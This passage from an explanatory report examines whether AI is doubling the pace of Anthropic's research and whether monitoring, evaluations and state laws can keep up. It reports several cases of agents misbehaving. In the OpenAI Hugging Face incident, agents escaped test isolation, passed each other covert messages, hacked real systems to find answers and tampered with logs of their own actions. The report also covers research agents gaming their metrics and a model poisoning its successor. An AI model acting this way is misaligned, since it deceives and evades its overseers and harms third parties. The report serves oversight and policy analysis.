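METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, though it calls this figure very uncertain.

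If AI accounts for 80% of the extra growth, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. In that case, AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace, a gain of about two-thirds.

The effect on software alone would be larger. Suppose that Anthropic matched the industry's usual rates before the acceleration, with training compute growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and that the index rises by the same amount each time the product of the two doubles. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, software would have to improve 3.3 times as fast for the index to rise twice as fast, which means efficiency growing about 36-fold a year instead of threefold. For the index to rise 1.3 times as fast, software would have to improve 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's true rates are not public, so these figures are only illustrations.

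METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. In an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

AI has sped up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were still minor, although researchers saw "signs of life" in the most important parts of model training. Progress can therefore double in speed well before anyone has an automated AI researcher.

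METR saw no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. This is evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour is useless without extra experiments. If that version were true, AI could hardly have caused most of the acceleration, unless it had also reduced the compute each experiment needed or made experiments more informative. But METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more data, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot tell which obstacles came closest to blocking progress.

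### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

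The METR team, which had access to the evidence, also disagreed internally, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of about two is the view of most of the staff who worked on the project.

METR also disclosed some possible threats to its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to judge. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress, but a higher figure would also bring the company closer to stricter obligations under its own safety policy.

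In the statement quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

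METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If the earlier pace had been 25% higher, for example, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing.

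### Anthropic's threshold

A doubling matters to Anthropic because of a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it both observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and considers AI automation a plausible cause.

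In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its models were nearing the top scores on its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

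The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so no current measurement can show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold that summer. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

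Crossing this threshold would not mean that AI can improve itself without people. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### Code, experiments and choices

According to earlier data from Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

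In a July note, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) asked how much an eightfold increase in code output speeds up research. If coding took half of a researcher's working day and became eight times as fast, while everything else stayed the same, the whole job would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. These results assume that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written before 2025, but AI may write longer programs to do the same thing, or write code for less important work. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

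AI has also become much better at experiments with a fixed goal, such as the test in which Claude made a small model train 52 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so nobody should expect a similar gain in real training runs.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

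These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, and its models won only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results imply that Mythos Preview would beat a researcher on most decisions only if more than about two-thirds of the researcher's choices were weak. It could still give a useful second opinion to someone who is stuck, if they can recognise a better suggestion. The judge was also a Claude model and may share the preferences of the models it judged.

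OpenAI has published less about the speed of its research, but the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, according to company figures in Cunningham and colleagues. That share must have started below 1% and cannot grow 100-fold again, so some of the resulting speedup may be a one-time gain from moving chips to a new use.

### Faster staff, more output and better models

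Estimates of AI's effect on research range from 1.4 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

| What was measured | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Anthropic researchers' estimate of their own output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 |
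| Technical workers' estimate of their speed, METR survey, early 2026 | 3 |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index, October 2026 | 1.9 |
| Technical workers' estimate of the value of their work, same survey | 1.4 to 2 |

The figure of 12 comes from informal staff polls on Slack and is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers it very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) raised similar objections in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, finding that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

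An outside estimate from the spring was much lower than what staff reported around the same time. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was making research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Anthropic's researchers estimated in March that they were producing four times as much, though the company suspected this was too high.

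People can work much faster without producing much more value, because they use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so counting them as four years saved exaggerates their value. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

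A company's output also grows more slowly than its employees' productivity when work piles up at a later stage, as it has in code review at Anthropic. AI has also helped Anthropic's staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Better models need compute as well as labour, which weakens the effect further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also has a one-third weight in research, making every researcher four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%. Even if software improves 60% faster as a result, overall progress speeds up by only about a quarter, because much of that progress comes from growth in training compute.

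By the same calculation, even a true 12-fold gain in productivity would make overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast, less than METR's estimate of two. Staff probably overstate their gains, which would widen the gap. Labour may matter more than its share of the cost suggests, for example because better researchers get more from each experiment. Otherwise, the index exaggerates the acceleration, or causes other than AI contributed more to it than METR thinks. The redacted evidence might show which explanation is right.

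### Developers who felt faster

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a METR experiment from early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

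The result applies to the tools of early 2025, before coding agents could work alone for hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that point towards AI speeding developers up, but the experiment had become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so leaving them out makes the average gain look smaller.

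The old trial is therefore weak evidence about whether AI speeds up programmers now. It is still good evidence that programmers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, even right after finishing a task. In METR's later survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial, and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable a year after that. The rise is more believable than the exact figures, because people who consistently overestimate the benefits of AI could still notice that it has become more useful.

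### Research without a fixed goal

AI agents are much less impressive when nobody gives them a clear goal, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's two case studies from August 2026 and METR's task of designing evaluations. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis by Trehan and Chopra (2026) of four attempts at autonomous research, which found that the AI chose poorly and made mistakes in carrying out its plans. They also report that recent models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In another study they cite, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, though an idea that reads well may still fail when someone tries it.

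These weaknesses are consistent with METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic still set the goals. A researcher who spends most of the day writing code and running experiments can work much faster even with an assistant that has no good ideas. In one experiment at Anthropic, agents designed all their own tests and outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, but people chose the problem and the scoring method.

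### The gain that would sustain itself

A company can double its pace of progress without starting an intelligence explosion. The acceleration might stop at that doubling, or last only as long as the company keeps adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a gain of about 15% in research productivity for each point on Epoch's capabilities index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15% more productive.

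The estimate that each point has recently added about 9% to researchers' productivity starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, that works out to about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the same 16 points to meet the threshold.

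That matches what staff reported in October, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. At the time, staff were using a newer model, which presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, so the required gain would be larger. They were also estimating their own productivity, which is only one part of the research effort.

The increase from about sixfold to 12-fold since Mythos 5 is more relevant, because the condition depends on what the latest improvements add. If overall research productivity doubled, the newer model would meet the threshold as long as it was less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. But if labour makes up a third of research effort, doubling labour productivity raises overall research productivity by only 26%, and the newer model could be at most about 1.5 points better to meet the threshold. Neither limit can be checked against public data, because Anthropic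 has not published scores for these models on Epoch's scale.

The threshold could also have moved. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, but they note that OpenAI's 100-fold increase implies much faster growth in effort. If effort now grows sixfold a year and efficiency still triples, r falls to about 0.6 and each point has to add about 25%. If efficiency instead grows 36-fold with the same growth in effort, as in the illustration based on METR's estimate, r is 2 and each point has to add only about 8%, slightly less than the 9% they estimated for recent models. This method of estimating r works best when growth is steady, so it is least reliable during an acceleration.

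Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the recent acceleration compounded, though she calls this extrapolation naive. It holds only if Anthropic is already above the threshold and stays there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives one reason it might not. AI could quickly find the easiest improvements to algorithms and then gain much less from each further attempt, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026) argue in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*. Anthropic's pace of progress could then stay near 2x for some time, or fall back, even while its models continued to improve.

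## Whether people could still monitor AI that improves this fast

A company that makes two years of progress in one has half as long to check each step. In July 2026, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter warning that AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). Monitoring could fall behind in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

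### More work than people can review

People don't read code any faster when AI writes it faster. Suppose an engineer used to spend 10% of the week reviewing code. If the amount of code per engineer grows eightfold, as it has at Anthropic, reviewing it with the same care takes 80% of the week. If the amount then doubles, reviewing it takes more than the whole week.

Human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This is partly reassuring, because it means code still waits for a person to review it. The danger is that a company in a hurry will shorten the wait by having people read less carefully or by letting AI approve the code.

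Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before the company adopts it. In a test on past changes, this automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which Anthropic's engineers had missed. That isn't enough to make up for eight times as much code. If the number of bugs per line stays the same and people keep missing the same share, catching a third of the missed bugs offsets only a 1.5-fold increase in code. To offset an eightfold increase, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight. Better code would lower the share it has to catch, and Anthropic expects Claude to write better code than its engineers before long.

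Research is harder to review than code. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's estimate, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. In such work, people set the goal and see the result but follow few of the steps in between.

### Staff who no longer do the work

Chan and colleagues warn that as people become less involved in research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them. One Anthropic employee said in mid-2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

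The company chose to publish these two remarks, and neither shows that anyone's skills have declined. Engineers who review AI's code all day might even get better at spotting its typical mistakes. It would be more serious if researchers lost their sense of how an experiment should behave, which they mostly acquire by running experiments themselves. Without it, a reviewer may accept a plausible but wrong result. A company whose staff had lost this sense would also find it hard to stop using an AI it no longer trusted.

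### Tests that reach their ceiling

When a model gets nearly everything on a test right, the test can establish only a minimum for its ability. Mythos Preview reached the upper end of what METR could measure in May 2026, and METR published results on much longer tasks in November. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in those six months.

By August, Anthropic's models had also reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests of research ability, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company therefore has to rely more on indirect evidence such as staff surveys, which are harder to interpret.

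Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR reviewed the report and concluded that the evidence did not support this. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

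METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release, including the results of its own tests. There were also no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. If METR had seen only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

The August report covered stronger models, and METR saw both the public and private versions. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It still judged the risk from that summer's models to be low, so it disputed the report's description of the trend more than its verdict on those models.

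Both reviews also came late. METR published the first in May, about three months after the report it covered, and the second on 5 November, 12 weeks after the one it covered. Judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training at least one stronger model, and probably two, during those 12 weeks, before outsiders could read a second opinion on the summer's models.

According to an article in the National Law Review, advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A model that passes even a newer test may therefore still act differently in real use.

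### Less time to learn from each model

Much of what people know about a model's safety comes from watching it in use. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) attributes part of this confidence to the weeks in which the public had already used the model without a major incident. If Opus 4.6 had spent those weeks building a stronger successor, that evidence would have come too late to affect the decision to let it.

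If a company keeps releasing a model every three months while AI progress doubles in speed, each release brings six months of progress at the old pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast, each release brings two and a half years' worth, and experience with the previous model is a less reliable guide to the next one. The company can keep the steps small by releasing models more often, but then it has less time to observe each one.

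Anthropic seems closer to the second situation. Its three newest models finished training only a month or two apart and were still unreleased when METR examined them, so there had been no public use to learn from.

Incidents also take time to understand. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading AI companies' agents, such as escaping from a test, fabricating results or doing something the user did not want. A full investigation of a single case could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A company that trains a new model every month or two may have replaced the model before the investigation ends. The findings are still useful if the new model fails in the same way, but nobody can be sure in advance that it will.

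### Flaws that pass to successors

An AI that helps build its successor may write some of the training data, score the successor's answers or choose the tests. A mistake in any of these can end up in the new model. An AI with a hidden aim might also pass it on deliberately, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" the successor. Anthropic describes a more gradual version, in which the rare misbehaviour of today's models becomes more frequent and less well understood with each generation, until people lose control.

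The risk of missing a serious flaw grows with the number of generations. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody catches, and its successors inherit the flaw. The chance that the newest model has such a flaw is about 8% after four generations and 18% after ten. A company that goes from four generations a year to ten therefore more than doubles its yearly risk, even if it checks each model just as well as before. Later tests might find the flaw, which would lower these figures. But if the flawed model helps design the tests, the chance of catching the flaw could shrink with each generation.

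This part of the argument rests mainly on reasoning, whereas companies and evaluators have already encountered the review bottleneck and the exhausted tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to complete the tests in isolation from one another, but they exchanged messages, got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the tests, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

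The National Law Review reports that OpenAI did not detect the attack until one of the targets had begun to track it. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, and OpenAI on 21 July.

OpenAI researchers revealed at a security conference in August that the agents had been leaving messages for each other since May. The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation* states that people did not notice. But in OpenAI's own account, published on 26 August, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and the company continued testing, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

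Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and most continued anyway. Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

No AI was improving itself in this case, and a decision to pause the tests might have prevented the attack. Faster monitoring would not have been enough if nobody acted on what it found. Speed still made the problem worse. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions, and at ten seconds each, a person would need more than 55 hours to read 20,000 of them.

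Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". Chan and colleagues wrote that the agents had also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. If more capable agents succeeded, investigators might have little left to examine.

Developers can take a long time to notice a problem even when no agent is hiding it. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Because of the gap, it revised its earlier assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. At twice the old pace of progress, a problem that lasts eleven months persists through as much model improvement as used to take almost two years.

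### AI that does the checking

People may be able to use AI to keep up. The same AI that speeds up research can also review code, read other agents' records and do safety research. Chan and colleagues accept that this could help. They think defences could keep pace with threats in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, because AI would speed up both.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment that tested part of this idea. Alignment research is work on making AI do what its developers intend. In the experiment, AI agents worked on a small version of a problem that people may face with superintelligence: how a weak supervisor can train a more capable system.

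A weak language model took the place of the human supervisor and produced the training examples for a stronger one. The researchers then measured how much of the gap between the two models this training recovered:

(score after weak supervision − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% on a set of questions and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect training, the strong model scores about 65% when it recovers 23% of the gap and just over 79% when it recovers 97%.

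Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The best method also worked on problems the agents had not seen, although less well. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems, the improvement was not statistically significant. The company had tried only one idea at this scale, with a simple scoring method, so the failure may reflect the limits of the trial more than those of automated research in general. But it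 does show that agents can find tricks that work only on the models and data they were given.

The agents also tried to cheat. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak supervisor. In coding, another ran the programs to get the right answers. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts, and concluded that automated researchers need tests they cannot tamper with and people who inspect their methods as well as their results.

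### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a larger experiment from August, in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score on average, while the proposals of six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours Claude, because it could test and revise its methods more than 150 times and the researchers could not revise theirs.

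The most relevant test partly resolved the doubts from April. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's staff had aligned in the usual way, closed 72%.

The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples, few enough for reviewers to check them all, which would help oversight. It also means that a small set of examples can greatly change a powerful model's behaviour, which is a reason to closely monitor any AI that writes them.

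Anthropic acknowledges that the test scores are only proxies for safe behaviour in real use. Some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to cover. The agents mostly refined methods that researchers had already published, so the results are weak evidence of how they would deal with a kind of failure that nobody had studied. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements last when a model is then trained extensively on other tasks, as models in development normally are.

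### Whether trustworthy checking can grow as fast as capability

These experiments make it hard to argue that AI cannot help with safety research. People disagree about whether checks that we have good reason to trust can improve as fast as the systems they check.

One reason for doubt is that capabilities are easier to score than safety. An agent can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it often has no such measure of whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. Anthropic chose the April problem because it had a clear score, and says most alignment problems are less tidy. The researchers conclude in the full report, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations, which AI still did badly in METR's November tests. Until this changes, automation will probably speed up capabilities research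 more than safety research.

Another worry is that AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI they review. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of serious problems, only 1% get past both. But if the second is a copy of the first and misses the same problems, 10% still get through, however many copies the company adds. The agents' silence in the Hugging Face incident adds only slightly to this worry, because nobody had assigned them to monitor each other.

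More optimistic people can reply that a company can use a weaker model to check its newest one, as in the experiment with Sonnet 5, instead of trusting the newest model to check itself. People could then concentrate on checking the weaker model. Anthropic also hopes that better methods of weak supervision would let it train AI to judge work that has no clear score. If that succeeded, the evaluation bottleneck would ease when it mattered most. Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem, and note that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

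Researchers could measure progress directly by planting known flaws and cheating attempts in the work of AI agents and recording what share the monitors catch. In the August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found cheating attempts in 39. The experiment had no planted cases, so the researchers could not know how many attempts the monitor had missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because models still tend to reveal such attempts in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

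The trend would be more informative than any single result. If a weaker model kept catching, say, 95% of planted flaws in the work of each new generation, checking would be keeping pace on flaws of that kind. If the share fell to 80% and then to 60%, the company would have evidence that it was losing the ability to supervise its models, perhaps before a serious incident. The planted flaws would have to become subtler as the models improved, or the test would become too easy to reveal a decline. Outside attempts to defeat the monitors can provide similar evidence. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

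Another way to measure oversight is to look at who notices real incidents first and what happens next. If companies' own monitors began to catch misbehaving agents within minutes, and staff then stopped the work, that would be good evidence that oversight was improving. Another case in which the victim noticed before the developer would be evidence against improvement, especially if the developer had already seen warning signs.

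Companies can also allow more time for the checks by keeping a new model away from work on its successor until the checks are finished, though they may fall behind competitors. Anthropic planned to have stronger security, and monitoring of everything inside its AI development, by the time AI doubled the pace of its progress. According to Rodriguez, the company reported in its latest stock market filing that it has crossed that threshold, but it has said nothing about its response except that it is evaluating the implications.

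## Whether laws and agreements could keep pace

Most laws on advanced AI set their deadlines in hours, days or months, however quickly the technology changes. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. An annual audit would then cover about ten years of progress at today's pace. A company with 15 days to report an incident would make five months' worth of progress before the deadline, and a company with 72 hours would make a month's worth.

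### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which all three define as models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the main deadlines, taken from the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

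| Requirement | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | – |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 months, or 1 month for 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 10 days |
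| Summarise the risks of internal use | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Review the company's safety framework | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year, from 2028 | 10 years |
| Outside audit | None | None | 1 year, from 2028 | 10 years |

Making the laws also took time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and the law takes effect about a year and a half after the vote. If AI research had become fully automated on the day of the vote, then by Chan and colleagues' estimate, progress would be ten times as fast by the time the law applied. In the meantime, AI would have advanced as much as it would in a little over three years at today's pace. California was quicker, and its law took effect about a year after the bill was introduced.

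A reporting deadline is useful only if something starts the clock. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
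- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The list does not include a sudden acceleration of research. The Hugging Face attack could plausibly fit only the last category, because the agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions. But lawyers could argue about whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The time limit also starts only when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI was slow to discover this one.

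The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 was about $65 billion a year, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. The money alone would not make a company slow down, though a fine could still embarrass it or worry its investors.

An intelligence explosion could also make the definitions out of date. Better algorithms have recently cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. If that trend ran ten times as fast for a year, a company could match a model that now takes 10^26 calculations to train using about 1/59,000 as many. Small developers could then train models as capable as today's best without coming under any of these laws. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions, but only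 once a year, and it can only recommend changes.

### Research behind closed doors

Self-improvement would happen inside a company, before customers could use the models involved. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that internal use deserves attention even if every released model is safe, because it determines which models the company can release later and how soon. Internal models may also run with fewer safeguards. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Customers, journalists and outside researchers, who often find the flaws in released models, never see these versions.

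California and New York address the internal use of AI models more directly than most governments. Their laws require large developers to explain how they manage its risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Kwon and Casper still find serious gaps. A company must review its safety measures before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. A developer could have thousands of agents running experiments, call this part of the model's development, and decide that the review isn't due yet.

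Companies also change internal models without a release date to mark the update. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples, a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a substantially different system. The company decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, so it could treat each small change as unimportant.

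Regulators will learn little from the quarterly reports. The companies send confidential summaries of their own risk assessments, without the underlying data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. California lets a company propose a different schedule if it is reasonable. New York is stricter in practice because its current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Companies must publish the longer transparency reports only when they make a model available to others. A developer that trained a new model every month and kept them all to itself would go through three generations between summaries and would not have to publish a report on any of them.

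Illinois adds an independent check by auditors, who will examine whether a company meets the law's requirements for safety frameworks. But the company writes its own framework, so auditors cannot enforce a limit on how fast research may accelerate unless the framework includes one.

European law has a similar weakness. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers internal use, because it applies to systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use". But developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

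### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

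The accord improves on the state laws because monitoring should begin during training and its deadlines are earlier. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are due to have outside auditors by 31 December, three months after signing, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Illinois passed its law in the summer of 2026 but will not require audits until 2028.

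The commitments are voluntary, however. Trump called them morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also has no common auditor or standard testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, so six companies could commission audits that nobody can compare. A company that fell behind a competitor could weaken its checks without breaking any law.

Drafts in Congress would go further. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would be far harder to ignore than the states' penalties. The draft would also stop states from regulating AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill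 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators proposed in September to let the government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. If the government could block a model only when a company wanted to release it, research inside the company could continue.

### Checks tied to progress

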